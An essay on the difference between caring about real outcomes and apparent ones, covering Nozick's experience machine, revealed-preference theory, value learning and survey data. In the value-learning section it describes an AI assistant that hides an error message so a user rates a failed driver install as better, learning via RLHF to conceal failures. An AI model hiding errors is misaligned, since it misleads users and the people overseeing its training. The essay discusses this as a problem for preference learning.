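# Preferences for real outcomes over apparent ones, and the problem they pose for learning human values from choices

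## Real outcomes, apparent outcomes and what choices record

A preference for a real outcome is about what is actually true, whether or not the person ever finds out, while a preference for an apparent outcome is about what the person sees or hears. Philosophers use the difference to ask whether anything besides experience makes a life go well. It matters more practically to researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) because many of them want to build systems that learn what people want by watching what they choose, and people choose based on what they see and believe.

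Ruth has been married to Martin for twenty years. He is attentive, remembers her birthdays and is good company. In one version of the story he loves her. In the other he feels nothing for her, stays for the house and the children, and pretends so well that she will never find out. Ruth sees and hears the same things in both. Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being*, lists the deceived spouse among the standard examples in the philosophy of well-being, along with Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experience they like. Most philosophers expect their readers to judge that Ruth's life goes worse in the second version. Perfect pretence is an idealisation, but spouses do keep things from each other. Friedberg and Stern (2010), in *Marriage, Divorce, and Asymmetric Information*, used a survey that asked husbands and wives how they would fare outside the marriage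 and how they thought their partner would fare. Spouses had private information about this, and in some couples one partner would have been happier out of the marriage while the other would have been less happy.

Suppose that an AI system is meant to learn what Ruth wants and help her get it. Over a year it observes that she turns down a job in another city, books a holiday for two and spends her Sundays with Martin. She would do all of this in either version, because she has the same evidence in both. "Ruth wants Martin to love her" and "Ruth wants Martin to behave lovingly" therefore fit these observations equally well, unless she happens to face a choice that distinguishes them. The difference matters once the system starts to help, because if it has settled on the second hypothesis, it would count coaching Martin to act more convincingly as a complete success.

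### Three things Ruth might care about

A little notation keeps the possibilities apart. It comes from Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, who study AI systems that learn from people with only a partial view of what the system did. The letter *s* stands for the real outcome: Martin loves Ruth, or he pretends. The letter *o* stands for the signal, which is the apparent outcome: his warmth, the birthday card, whatever friends tell her. B(*s*|*o*) is the belief, meaning the probability that Ruth gives to *s* once she has received *o*. Each of these can be the thing that she values, and each needs its own utility function, a rule that gives a higher number to whatever she likes better:

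- *u*(*s*) depends on the real outcome. Ruth wants Martin to love her.
- *v*(*o*) depends on the signal. Ruth wants the warmth and the cards.
- *w*(B) depends on the belief, with B short for the whole of B(*s*|*o*). Ruth wants to feel sure that he loves her.

To illustrate the three with invented numbers, suppose Ruth is 95 per cent confident that Martin loves her, and let *u* be 10 if he does and −10 if he is pretending.

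| | Martin loves Ruth | Martin pretends |
|---|---|---|
| Signal *o* | warmth, cards | warmth, cards |
| Ruth's belief that he loves her | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| *u*(*s*) | 10 | −10 |
| *v*(*o*) | 9 | 9 |
| *w*(B) | 9 | 9 |

Only *u* differs between the columns. Ruth cannot observe the value of *u* directly, so she can at best average it over her belief, which gives 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9, the same figure as in the last two rows. She therefore judges her marriage the same way whichever of the three functions she has.

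That average, her expected utility, is easy to confuse with *w*. Both involve beliefs, but in the average her belief only weights something else she values, whereas in *w* she values the belief itself. *Belief-Based Utility* (2018), a set of economics lecture slides, summarises the standard theory as "Beliefs over utility, not utility over beliefs". Expected utility rises in a straight line with probability, so for Ruth a move from 50 to 60 per cent confidence adds two units, as does a move from 90 to 100 per cent. *w* need not rise in a straight line. If the last doubt is what torments her, getting rid of it may be worth far more than any earlier step.

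Economists now take *w* seriously. In *Thoughts and Players*, Molnar and Loewenstein define belief-based utility as the utility people get directly from holding a belief, whether or not it is accurate. They trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, whose list of pleasures and pains included those of memory, expectation and a good name. Economists later treated beliefs purely as inputs to decisions, which Molnar and Loewenstein describe as a long detour. One of their examples is a model by George Akerlof and William Dickens, in which well-informed workers in a dangerous industry choose to believe their jobs are safer than they are. This belief spares them the fear of an accident, but it also leads them to take fewer precautions. They still care about their physical safety, so a single person can hold both *u* and *w* and trade one against the other.

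The same signal can also lead to different beliefs. If a trusting wife and a suspicious wife receive the same card, they will draw different conclusions from it, so *w* differs even though *v* is the same.

Hawkins raises a distinction that the three functions do not cover. Somebody who recoils from Ruth's second marriage may object that she is unloved or that she is ignorant of her own life. Hawkins separates these objections by considering the four combinations of two facts, whether the person gets what she wants and whether she knows if she does. A Ruth who cares only about being loved is indifferent between the two lives in which Martin loves her, and prefers both to the other two. A Ruth who cares only about knowing whether he loves her prefers the two lives with knowledge, including the one in which she knows that he does not. This second Ruth values a match between *s* and B, so her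 utility function has to take both as inputs. An assistant would treat the two women very differently, since it could serve the first without telling her anything.

### Revealed preference

Economists tried to infer what people want from their behaviour long before computer scientists did. In 1938 Paul Samuelson complained in the journal *Economica* that his fellow economists had discredited utility as a psychological idea and yet kept "vestigial traces of the utility concept" in their theory of the consumer. He wanted to start from what an observer can see, which is prices and purchases. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, explain the basic step, which is that if a shopper buys bundle *x* when bundle *y* cost no more, the observer infers from the purchase that the shopper prefers *x* to *y*.

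The inference can fail, and Samuelson's weak axiom can be used to detect this. Suppose apples cost £1 and pears £2, and a shopper spends £10 on two apples and four pears. Four apples and two pears would have cost £8, so the shopper has revealed a preference for the first basket over the second. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper pays £10 for four apples and two pears when the first basket would have cost £8. These purchases violate the axiom, and no single fixed ranking explains both. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the test to longer cycles, such as when a shopper's purchases reveal a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that a finite list of purchases passes a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's test if and only if there is a utility function that all of them maximise (leaving aside trivial functions that rate every basket the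 same).

So a stack of receipts can yield a utility function without any questions about the shopper's mind, but only with an assumption about what the shopper knows. Beck (2024) observes in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that models of consumer choice usually leave beliefs out because they take every belief to be correct. In the notation above, B(*s*|*o*) equals 1 for the true *s*. Signal, belief and fact then always agree, so *u*, *v* and *w* can't be distinguished from purchases. This assumption does little harm when the choice is between apples and pears.

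It does harm in other cases, such as one Beck borrows from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam swallows a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. An observer who writes down "Sam prefers wasabi" will predict Sam's next meal badly. Beck uses the case against the view that preferences are just patterns in choice, since the same preference produces a different choice when the belief changes. Defenders of that view have replies, but whoever is right, an observer needs to know what the chooser took the options to be in order to infer a preference from a choice.

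Sam's mistake also lasts about a second. Sam will not repeat it, and more data will soon correct the record. More data will not correct the record for Ruth, because nothing ever happens to her that would reveal her mistake. Afriat's test can't detect it either, since it compares choices only with one another and not with the facts. A person whom others deceive in the same way every day can pass it. The observer's conclusion about Ruth then depends on how the observer describes her options. An observer who knows that Martin pretends, and assumes that Ruth knows too, will wrongly conclude that she prefers a loveless marriage to living alone. An observer who describes the option by how it looks will conclude that she prefers an affectionate husband, which is true but leaves out what may matter most to her.

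### How machines learn values from people

Value learning is the project of having an AI system infer what people want from evidence, instead of giving it a goal that a programmer writes by hand. Daniel Dewey suggested it in 2011, according to *Value Learning*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum about AI and rationality. The motive, Soares explains in *The Value Learning Problem*, is that a machine acts as its programmers programmed it, and their formal specification could be a poor match for what they meant. The evidence can be anything that bears on what people want, but Soares pays particular attention to labelled examples, which are cases with a person's verdict attached.

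Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of what a person did in each situation and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would roughly maximise. A reward function scores the states of the world that a system can reach. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from that function and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse method assumes, according to *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), that the person acts effectively in pursuit of their aims.

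In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person compares two outputs of a model, such as two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to fit a reward model, a second program that predicts which output people will favour, and then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Lang and colleagues name ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude among the systems tuned with RLHF or its variants.

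Both methods descend from revealed preference. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace this history in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and note that the machine versions also allow for mistakes. The usual formula makes the probability of a choice *c* proportional to exp(β × expected utility of *c*). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always taking the best option. With two options whose expected utilities differ by 1, the person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 99 per cent of the time at β = 5. These mistakes are random and average out over many choices, whereas Ruth chooses well given what she believes. The formula describes her correctly only if expected utility is calculated from her beliefs rather than from the facts. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and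 irrationalities*, argue more generally that behaviour alone never determines what a person prefers, and that the designer has to add assumptions about how preferences lead to actions.

Lang and colleagues give a software example that shows the harm the wrong assumption can do. An AI assistant tries twice to install a graphics driver and fails both times. In one run the error message stays on the screen, and in the other the assistant redirects the message so that the user never sees it. The user thinks the run with the clean screen went better and reports preferring it. Standard RLHF treats this as a comparison of two real outcomes, *s* and *s*′, but the user compared two signals, *o* and *o*′, through the belief B(*s*|*o*). The assistant therefore learns to hide errors. The data misrepresent the user's preference even though it is uncontroversial here that the user wants a working driver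 and not a clean screen for its own sake.

How much this matters depends on how the system uses what it has learned. *What is ambitious value learning?* contrasts imitation, which at best matches human performance, with trying to learn a utility function that a more capable system could pursue further than people can. An imitator of Ruth would keep booking holidays for two. A system that pursues an inferred *v* has reason to look for better signals than any Martin has yet produced, including signals that don't come from love.

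### Three candidate targets

There are three main candidates for which facts about Ruth should settle whether she values *s*, *o* or B.

Her observed choices are what she did when she had real options, while her stated preferences are what she reports when asked, without having to act on the answer. Companies have used both. Gorman and Armstrong recount that Netflix based its prize competition for recommendation algorithms on customers' DVD ratings, which are stated preferences, and later turned to what customers watched and whether they kept subscribing. RLHF is a borderline case. The rater does choose between outputs, but the choice seldom affects her, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class such comparisons as stated preferences.

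Ruth's reflective preferences are those she would hold after learning the relevant facts and thinking the matter through. Philosophers know the idea from informed-desire theories of well-being, which Hawkins associates with John Rawls and Peter Railton. These theories equate a person's good with what she would want if she were fully informed and rational. Ruth might need to understand that a perfect pretence is possible, and then work out whether she would want to know about it. If she has never thought about this, her choices and answers so far don't contain the preference, and a system that targets it has to estimate what she would conclude.

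## Why people refuse a perfectly simulated life

If a person never has to choose between being loved and seeming to be loved, her behaviour can't reveal which she wants. Philosophers get round this by imagining the choice. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes the best-known case, a machine that would give a person a perfectly simulated life. Most people who hear about it say they would stay out of it. Their reasons matter as much as the refusal, because a person might refuse out of attachment to the real world, or only because she expects the machine to break.

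### Nozick's machine

In Nozick's 1974 version, a person floats in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate her brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She plugs in for life and chooses her experiences beforehand, drawing on a library of other people's lives. Every two years she comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next set. Inside the tank, she believes everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so she doesn't need to stay outside to look after them. Nozick sets aside the question of who would service the machines.

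These stipulations remove reasons for refusing that are irrelevant to Nozick's question of whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside. But the breaks every two years introduced another such reason. *The Experience Machine*, Lorenzo Buscicchi's survey of the debate in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that some participants in a later study refused because coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a complaint about how the life would feel. In Nozick's 1989 version, a person enters for the rest of her life, without breaks, and doesn't remember entering. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and an optional random device keeps the future uncertain for anyone who likes surprises. Nozick also sets aside whether the machine is better than a life of torture and whether anyone can know that she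 isn't already in a machine, and he has no objection to a short visit.

Nozick gives three reasons for refusing a perfectly simulated life. First, people want to do certain things, and sometimes they want the experience only because they want to do the thing. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind. Nozick calls such a person "an indeterminate blob" and describes plugging in as "a kind of suicide". Third, they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people could construct. By 1989 he had added the more ordinary reason that people want their important beliefs to be true and their emotions to fit the facts. The New Statesman (2025) draws a comparison with the heroine of Woody Allen's film *The Purple Rose of Cairo*, who consoles herself that "you can't have everything" after falling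 in love with a character in a movie.

Nozick tests these reasons by imagining machines that supply whatever the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine turns its user into the sort of person she would like to be. He thinks that nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine, so people must want something more than good experiences and a good character. A result machine produces in the world any result that its user would have produced, such as a real novel that people read. Nozick finds it disturbing that such machines would live people's lives for them, even if nothing were faked and the user had no false beliefs.

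The real outcome a person cares about can include who brought it about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, takes a similar view in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. When he judges a possible future, he considers whether people got there by their own efforts, even if they would never know that someone else had arranged it. An assistant that achieved every result a person asked for could still leave out part of what she wanted, because she may have wanted to achieve some of them herself.

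### Taking away the machine

People may refuse the machine because it is alien, because it might go wrong, or because they would have to leave the life they already have, so their refusal may not show that they care whether their experiences are real. The philosopher Shelly Kagan avoids these problems with a story about two businessmen that involves no new technology and no decision to enter a simulation. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) retell it in the slides for a talk. Both men die believing that they had a loving wife, adoring children, a successful business and the respect of their community. One of them was right, but the other man's wife was cheating on him, his children and neighbours were using him, and his business partner had been stealing from the firm, which would soon be bankrupt. Nozick similarly pointed out in 1989 that few parents would wish their child a contented life built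 on deceptions that the child never detects.

Ordinary deception requires deceivers, so a reader who pities the second businessman may be reacting to how badly other people treated him. Nozick's story involves no such mistreatment. Hawkins also observes that Kagan combines the unfaithful spouse, the false friends and the failed project in one man, so we can't tell which of them produced the reader's judgement.

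Roger Crisp removes the choice to enter the machine and compares two lives instead. The first is pleasant, rich and freely chosen, and includes a great novel, important scientific discoveries, courage, wit and love. The second feels exactly the same at every moment but takes place inside an experience machine. In Eden Lin's version, the person in the machine also has nobody who cares about him or depends on him. Neither person ever moves from one kind of life to the other, so neither fear of the move nor status quo bias (the tendency to favour the present state of affairs because it is the present one) can explain a reader's verdict. In the notation used for Ruth's marriage, the two lives share every signal *o* and every belief B and differ only in *s*, so anyone who ranks the real life higher can't be judging by *v* or *w*.

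Crisp's comparison is cleaner, but it may be a weaker argument against hedonism, Nozick's main target. Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, thinks it is much easier to accept the hedonist's verdict that Crisp's two lives are equally good than the verdict that someone halfway through her life would do best to plug in. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral considerations still affect how people judge the two lives, since the real scientist contributes something to the world and the simulated one doesn't.

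Weijers and Nicholls raise a further difficulty, which they call the freebie problem. The machine life offers no extra pleasure, so a sensible person can choose the real life without giving up any pleasure, and she will do so unless she is completely certain that reality is worthless. They score both lives 7 out of 10 for experience, and for reality they give the real life 9 and the machine life 1. Suppose a reader is 99 per cent sure that only experience counts, and gives the remaining 1 per cent to a rival theory on which a point of reality is worth as much as a point of experience. She values the real life at 7 + 0.01 × 9 = 7.09 and the machine life at 7 + 0.01 × 1 = 7.01, so she picks the real life although she is very nearly a hedonist.

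If the machine life instead scores 9 for experience, it is worth 9.01 to her, the real life is still worth 7.09, and she plugs in. If *p* is the probability she gives to the rival theory, she prefers the real life only when 8*p* is greater than 2, that is, when *p* exceeds 25 per cent. Nozick's original offer has this form, because it sets bliss against reality. Weijers and Nicholls therefore recommend going back to a trade-off, by asking people to rate the lives of two strangers from 1 to 10. One stranger is very happy but spends their whole life in a machine that works perfectly, and the other lives a real life that is only slightly happy. For anyone trying to learn preferences, a choice between lives that feel identical can show at most which one people prefer. Measuring how strongly they prefer it requires a choice in which they have to give up something, such as happiness, to get it.

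### What would satisfy the desire

What people's desires are about partly explains these reactions. Suppose a father wants his daughter to get home safely. If she does, he has what he wanted, even if her phone is dead and he lies awake all night. If she is in hospital and a stranger uses her phone to text him that all is well, he sleeps soundly but does not have what he wanted. Whether his desire is fulfilled depends on her safety, not on what he believes about it. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, makes the general point that fulfilling a desire requires only that the thing desired is the case, not that the person feels fulfilled.

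The father does feel relief when he reads the text, but he feels it because he thinks his daughter is safe. Nozick similarly describes a person living in a web of undetected deceptions, who takes pleasure in his children's love because he thinks they love him. Nozick says of all the things this person enjoys that "he wants them to be so." A pill that made the father certain of his daughter's safety, whatever had happened to her, would relieve him without making her any safer. Yudkowsky recalls a similar conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that the real thing couldn't compete. Stock seemed surprised when Yudkowsky said he would make sure never to take them.

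This argument explains what satisfies a desire once we know what the desire is for. It can't establish that a particular person's desire is about the world rather than their own experience. Some people who call a doctor at midnight mostly want to hear that nothing is wrong, and hearing it satisfies that desire. A desire about the world can also include experience. Yudkowsky sees no value in a screensaver that draws beautiful pictures nobody will ever see. For full value, he wants both a genuine discovery and a person who takes joy in it.

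In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels for the stranger and strongly wants him to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it. Parfit has what he wanted, but it is hard to believe that his life has gone better. The theory that a person's good is the fulfilment of all her desires implies that it has, so Parfit rejects that theory.

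Parfit proposes to count only desires about one's own life, a view he calls the Success Theory. He imagines being an exile who can never learn what becomes of his children. Under this theory, an avalanche that kills one of them isn't bad for him. But if their lives go wrong because of mistakes he made in raising them, that is bad for him, because he wanted to be a successful parent and wasn't. This is so even though he never finds out, and Parfit argues it would be so even if he were dead. Heathwood replies that the restriction excludes too much. A devoted fan's desire for her team to win isn't about her own life, yet a win seems to be good for her.

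Hawkins considers a different repair, without committing herself to it. Events in the world might have value for people, but only when they know about them. Actually running a marathon would then benefit someone who knows they ran it, while the exile would gain nothing from successes he never hears of. She sees a problem with this view, since if bad events harm people only once they learn of them, anyone able to hide them has a reason to do so. She answers by treating accurate knowledge of one's own life as a further good, so that learning something terrible would be good for a person in one way and bad in another.

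Whichever theory is right, Parfit wanted the stranger to recover. Suppose a helper could either pay for the stranger's treatment or send Parfit a forged letter announcing a recovery. Only the treatment would give him what he wanted, even though the letter would do more for his peace of mind. He wanted a real outcome, whether or not getting it would benefit him.

### How hedonists reply

Hedonists have to explain why so many people reject a machine that, on their theory, offers a better life than the one they have. In *In Defense of Happiness*, Silverstein (2000) argues that Nozick switches between two meanings of "matters": that a person cares about something, and that it makes her life go better. Silverstein accepts that people care about more than their experiences, but denies that this shows what is good for them, because people often want things that do them no good. He imagines a world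 where tobacco companies have added a chemical that makes nearly everyone crave cigarettes for their own sake, without enjoying them, and where people turn down a cure. Almost everyone there wants to smoke more than anything else, but it is hard to believe that smoking makes their lives go well.

Silverstein also offers a theory of where the desire for reality comes from. Drawing on Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, he holds that a desire grows stronger when acting on it brings happiness and weaker when it brings misery. For example, he might take up philosophy because he enjoys it, come to want it for its own sake, and continue for a while after the enjoyment has gone. People who pursue happiness directly tend to miss it, as Henry Sidgwick observed, so they learn from experience to want other things. They also learn that deception nearly always ends in suffering, so they come to want the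 truth. On this account, people who refuse the machine are acting on a desire that usually serves their happiness, in one of the rare situations where it does not. Crisp, himself a hedonist, adds an evolutionary story in which early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who valued real accomplishment became better hunters and earned a larger share of what the group had.

Bramble asks how a desire for contact with reality that someone acquired through pleasure would lead her to judge that such contact is good for people in general. He also offers himself as a counterexample, since he finds it highly intuitive that plugging in wouldn't be best for a person but doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. And if the origins of these judgements discredit them, hedonists need to explain why the judgement that happiness is good isn't discredited too. The Internet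 Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the theory makes pleasure the source of every desire, when the people who refuse the machine seem to be evidence against that. Silverstein says that happiness need only be a large part of the explanation. The encyclopedia accepts a weaker version, in which some people refuse because they find the thought of plugging in unpleasant.

However, Silverstein's theory still implies that people want things besides happiness, because a desire that began as a means to happiness can persist when it no longer brings happiness.

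Another defence holds that whatever never reaches a person's experience can't affect her life. The blog post *confusing welfare and happiness* (2009) answers that "affect" has two meanings here. Martin's pretence changes nothing inside Ruth, but she may still have reason to care about it for her own sake, and the first point doesn't rule out the second without further argument. Kagan offers such an argument, although he invented the deceived businessman. He argues that a benefit must change the person who receives it, and that a person is no more than her mind and body, so a fact that changes neither can't benefit her. Hawkins finds this persuasive for events that someone never hears about, but less so for knowledge, which is a relation between a person and the world and does seem to benefit people.

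Some people may also refuse because they doubt they would survive. If the machine has to erase the memory of plugging in, the person who wakes up inside it may be somebody else, and refusing the machine would just be refusing to die. Bramble replies that it would still seem bad for a person if someone else connected her while she slept, when there would be no memory to erase. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw's version of the worry is harder to answer. An ordinary person who suddenly found herself rivalling Proust would think it odd, so the machine would have to alter much more than one memory to make her experiences believable. The encyclopedia treats both worries as failures to accept the story as Nozick tells it, since he plainly means the person to survive. They don't arise for Crisp's two lives, which contain no moment of entry. They do affect what an observer may infer from a refusal,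 because a person who refuses because she thinks the machine would kill her has shown that she wants to live, and may have no view about reality and appearance.

### What is good for people and what people want

Philosophers still dispute whether contact with reality makes a person's life go better for her. The claim that people prefer real outcomes to convincing appearances is a separate one, about people's preferences rather than their well-being. The philosopher Fred Feldman thinks Nozick makes only this second claim in his 1974 text, because he writes about what matters to us and what we would choose, and never mentions welfare. Bramble, who reports this reading, prefers to interpret Nozick by the 1989 version, in which Nozick writes that the connection to actuality is important "whether or not we desire it".

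Weijers and Nicholls set out a version of the argument against hedonism that moves from what people value to what is good for them. Most reasonable people say they would prefer reality, even when told to ignore their responsibilities. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake. The best explanation of that is that reality is good for people in itself, so hedonism is false.

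Value learning requires only a description of what people care about. To help Ruth get what she wants, a system has to learn whether Martin's real feelings matter to her, but it doesn't have to determine whether they make her life go better. Silverstein's main criticism therefore doesn't threaten value learning. He grants that people care about more than experience and rejects only the final inference, from what they care about to what makes their lives go better. Weijers and Nicholls do threaten it, because they think that experiments undermine the earlier steps too. A system designed to promote people's welfare regardless of their preferences would also need the thesis about well-being.

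The two claims lead to different conclusions about the minority who would gladly plug in. It seems to Bramble that these people are making some kind of mistake and would miss out on something. If he is right, the machine isn't best for them, but they still want it, and a system that learns preferences should record that.

They also lead to different treatments of moral reasons. The encyclopedia quotes a philosopher who refused the machine because "I cannot ignore my husband and son". In the debate about well-being, such answers are irrelevant because the question is what would be best for the person who plugs in. Nozick tried to remove them by letting everyone else plug in too. According to the encyclopedia, readers probably can't set their morals aside on request. It adds that even someone who cares only about everyone's happiness has a moral reason to stay out, since outside she might persuade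 two other people to enter. Silverstein adds that people may find life in a tank ugly or unworthy of a human being, and he sees no way to change the story to remove these reactions.

A value learner has no reason to remove any of this. The woman who stays out of the machine for her husband and son wants them to have a real wife and mother. That is as much a preference for a real outcome as any wish she has for herself. But the system should record her reason along with her choice. If her husband and son were already in the machine, she might follow them, and a system that had recorded only that she prefers reality would predict that she would stay out.

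Some other reasons for refusing are no evidence of a preference for reality, even though they lead to the same choice.

| Reason for refusing | Support for the well-being thesis | What a value learner should record |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to write a novel, and feeling as if she had written one isn't enough | Some, if her desires are a guide to what is good for her | A preference for a real outcome |
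| Her husband and son need her | None, because the reason is moral | A preference for a real outcome |
| Life in a tank strikes her as ugly or unworthy | None, because she is applying a different standard | A preference about how she really lives |
| She expects the machine to break down | None | A belief about the machine, which better information could change |
| She thinks that losing her memory would kill her | None | A wish to survive and a belief about memory |
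| She would rather keep whatever life she has | None | A pull towards the present that could equally keep her inside the machine |

A refusal alone is consistent with every row, and one person may have several of these reasons at once. To find out which reasons she has, an observer has to ask her or change the offer. Silverstein, for example, suggests letting people sample the machine before they commit their lives to it. Anyone who had refused only for fear of a breakdown would then probably go in.

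## What surveys and experiments find

Nozick presumed that almost everybody would refuse his machine, and for decades most philosophers accepted this. Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, tested the claim on 15 August 2012 by surveying four first-year university classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven versions of the machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers reports that 66 of the 79 students who read Nozick's own version, or 84 per cent, preferred to live in reality. The philosophy students did not differ significantly from the marketing students. In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 71 per cent of their participants refused the machine.

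Weijers also asked the students to explain their choice. Eight of the 66 who refused gave uninformative answers. Others gave reasons that philosophers had predicted, including some that show the student had not fully accepted the story. Weijers warns against relying on these explanations, because people often form a judgement without knowing what caused it, and some of the students may have made up a justification afterwards. A safer way to find out what causes the refusals is to change one feature of the offer and see whether the answers change.

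### Starting inside the machine

In 2010, Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy whether they would leave a simulated life, rather than enter one. In his scenario, as the Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to the door, apologises for a mix-up and explains that the reader's whole life so far has been a computer program fed to her brain. He offers to unplug her. De Brigard varied what the students learned about the life outside. Reality was chosen by 54 per cent of those who learned nothing about it, 50 per cent of those who learned that they were really a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco, and 13 per cent of those who learned that they were really in a maximum-security prison.

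The 13 per cent figure that people tend to quote comes from three people in a group of 24, so the true share could easily lie anywhere between about 4 and 31 per cent. More importantly, these 24 people were choosing between the life they knew and a prison cell, so the figure isn't good evidence that seven out of eight of us would pick a simulation over the truth. Someone who cares a lot about reality might still stay plugged in to avoid prison, just as she might plug in to escape torture, a case Nozick deliberately set aside.

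The version that gives no details of the outside world is more comparable to Nozick's. A large majority of people refuse to enter Nozick's machine, but only about half of De Brigard's students chose to leave theirs. If people cared only about reality, nearly all of the students should have left.

De Brigard explains the difference by status quo bias. The evidence for this bias comes mostly from more ordinary choices, and *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) collects several examples. In one experiment, students who filled out a survey received either a mug or a chocolate bar, at random, and could then swap it for the other for free. Only about 10 per cent did, although random assignment should have given about half of them the item they liked less, whichever item was more popular. In another study, researchers offered electricity customers six combinations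 of price and reliability and marked one as the customer's current service. About 60 per cent of the customers with reliable, expensive power preferred to keep it, as did 58 per cent of those with cheaper, less reliable power. In each group, only 6 per cent preferred the other group's service.

Psychologists trace much of this to the way people weigh losses. According to Weijers, we value a gain about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. Suppose a new life would give someone 15 units of good things she lacks and take away 10 units of good things she has. She would be 5 units better off, but if losses count double, she will see the trade as 15 against 20 and decline. To enter Nozick's machine, people would have to give up everything they have for something they have never tried, so this kind of bias could lead many to refuse even if they don't care about reality.

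Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006 as a way to detect status quo bias. If someone objects to a change in one direction, the test asks whether she would also object to a change in the opposite direction. If she would, she must think that things are already at their best point. Unless she can explain why, both objections more likely come from attachment to the present. The test can be applied to the experience machine by asking people to suppose that they already live in a simulation and could leave it for reality. Someone who refuses to enter the machine because she values reality should want to leave the simulation, while someone who refuses because she dislikes upheaval should want to stay.

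Weijers wrote a reversal of his own, called the Trip to Reality. The reader is at a conference when someone tells her that she is in an experience machine and offers her two pills. She takes the blue one and wakes up in a world much like her old one, but a little duller. Nearly all her friends and family are either in machines or never existed. Her father is there, but after a few conversations she realizes he isn't the man she knew. The red pill would send her back and erase her memory of the trip. Weijers says far more people choose the machine here than in Nozick's version, but he bases this on his experience of presenting both cases, not on a count.

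A rough calculation shows how much status quo bias could matter. Suppose that some people choose reality wherever they start, others stay wherever they are, and the rest choose the machine wherever they start. The first two groups would both refuse Nozick's machine, and 84 per cent of Weijers's students refused it. Only the first group would leave De Brigard's machine when nothing is said about life outside it, and 54 per cent of his students chose to leave. The difference implies that 30 per cent are stayers, or 17 per cent if we use Hindriks and Douven's refusal rate of 71 per cent instead of 84. On these figures, the bias accounts for about a quarter to just over a third of refusals, and most refusers would choose reality from either starting point. The comparison is imperfect because the samples differ and because Nozick's machine promises bliss, while De Brigard's offers only more of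 the same life.

Basil Smith criticised De Brigard's experiments in 2011. According to Weijers's summary, Smith objected that the groups were too small and contained only students, and that De Brigard gave too little information about his procedure. Smith also objected that someone who unplugs in these scenarios loses everyone she knows and starts again without a friend, so she may stay for the company and not out of inertia. His own experiments suggest that this loss of relationships may have made status quo bias look considerably stronger than it was. The small student samples turned out to matter less. When Smith tested a similar scenario on a varied group of people in two countries, 71 per cent stayed in the machine, compared with 59 per cent in a version of De Brigard's that stressed how different the outside life would be. Weijers thinks most of the gap could come from Smith's extra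 emphasis on having to start a new life. He accepts the point about relationships but still thinks status quo bias had a real effect.

Smith's broadest objection is that nobody filling in a survey can fully adopt the state of mind of a person facing such a decision. Weijers disputes this elsewhere. If Smith is right, the objection applies to Nozick's 84 per cent as much as to De Brigard's 54 per cent, and we would have to give up this kind of evidence altogether.

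De Brigard restates his case in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). He adds risk aversion to the factors that might explain a refusal, and points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, whose users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. Risk aversion is a fair addition, because an unfamiliar life is risky whether people are entering a simulation or leaving one. Second Life is weaker evidence, because its users know where they are and the other people they meet there are real, so they haven't given up the things that made Nozick's readers refuse. De Brigard's data also fall well short of supporting his new title. About half of his students chose to leave the only life they knew for a reality they had been told nothing about, which is hard to explain if reality doesn't matter to them.

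### Boris and the pleasant machine

Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the reversed offer shifts status quo bias toward the machine rather than removing it, because the machine is now the life that people know. Weijers had noticed this too and tried to write a scenario in which neither option is the status quo for the person choosing.

One survey scenario concerns a stranger called Boris, who has just found out that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He must now choose one or the other for good, and whichever he chooses, he will forget choosing and believe that he is in reality. Respondents imagine that they have tried such a machine and know that life in it feels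 free and sometimes difficult, but also far more enjoyable and varied. They ignore the effects on Boris's family, friends and society, and assume that the machine never fails. They then tick a box to say which life would be best for Boris himself.

In this version 54.5 per cent chose the machine. Rowland reports 82 respondents, but Weijers's notes mention 77, which fits the percentage better (42 out of 77 is 54.5 per cent). Either way, the result is too close to an even split to show which side has the majority. Weijers concludes that the scenario provides no strong evidence for or against the view that only states of mind make a life go well.

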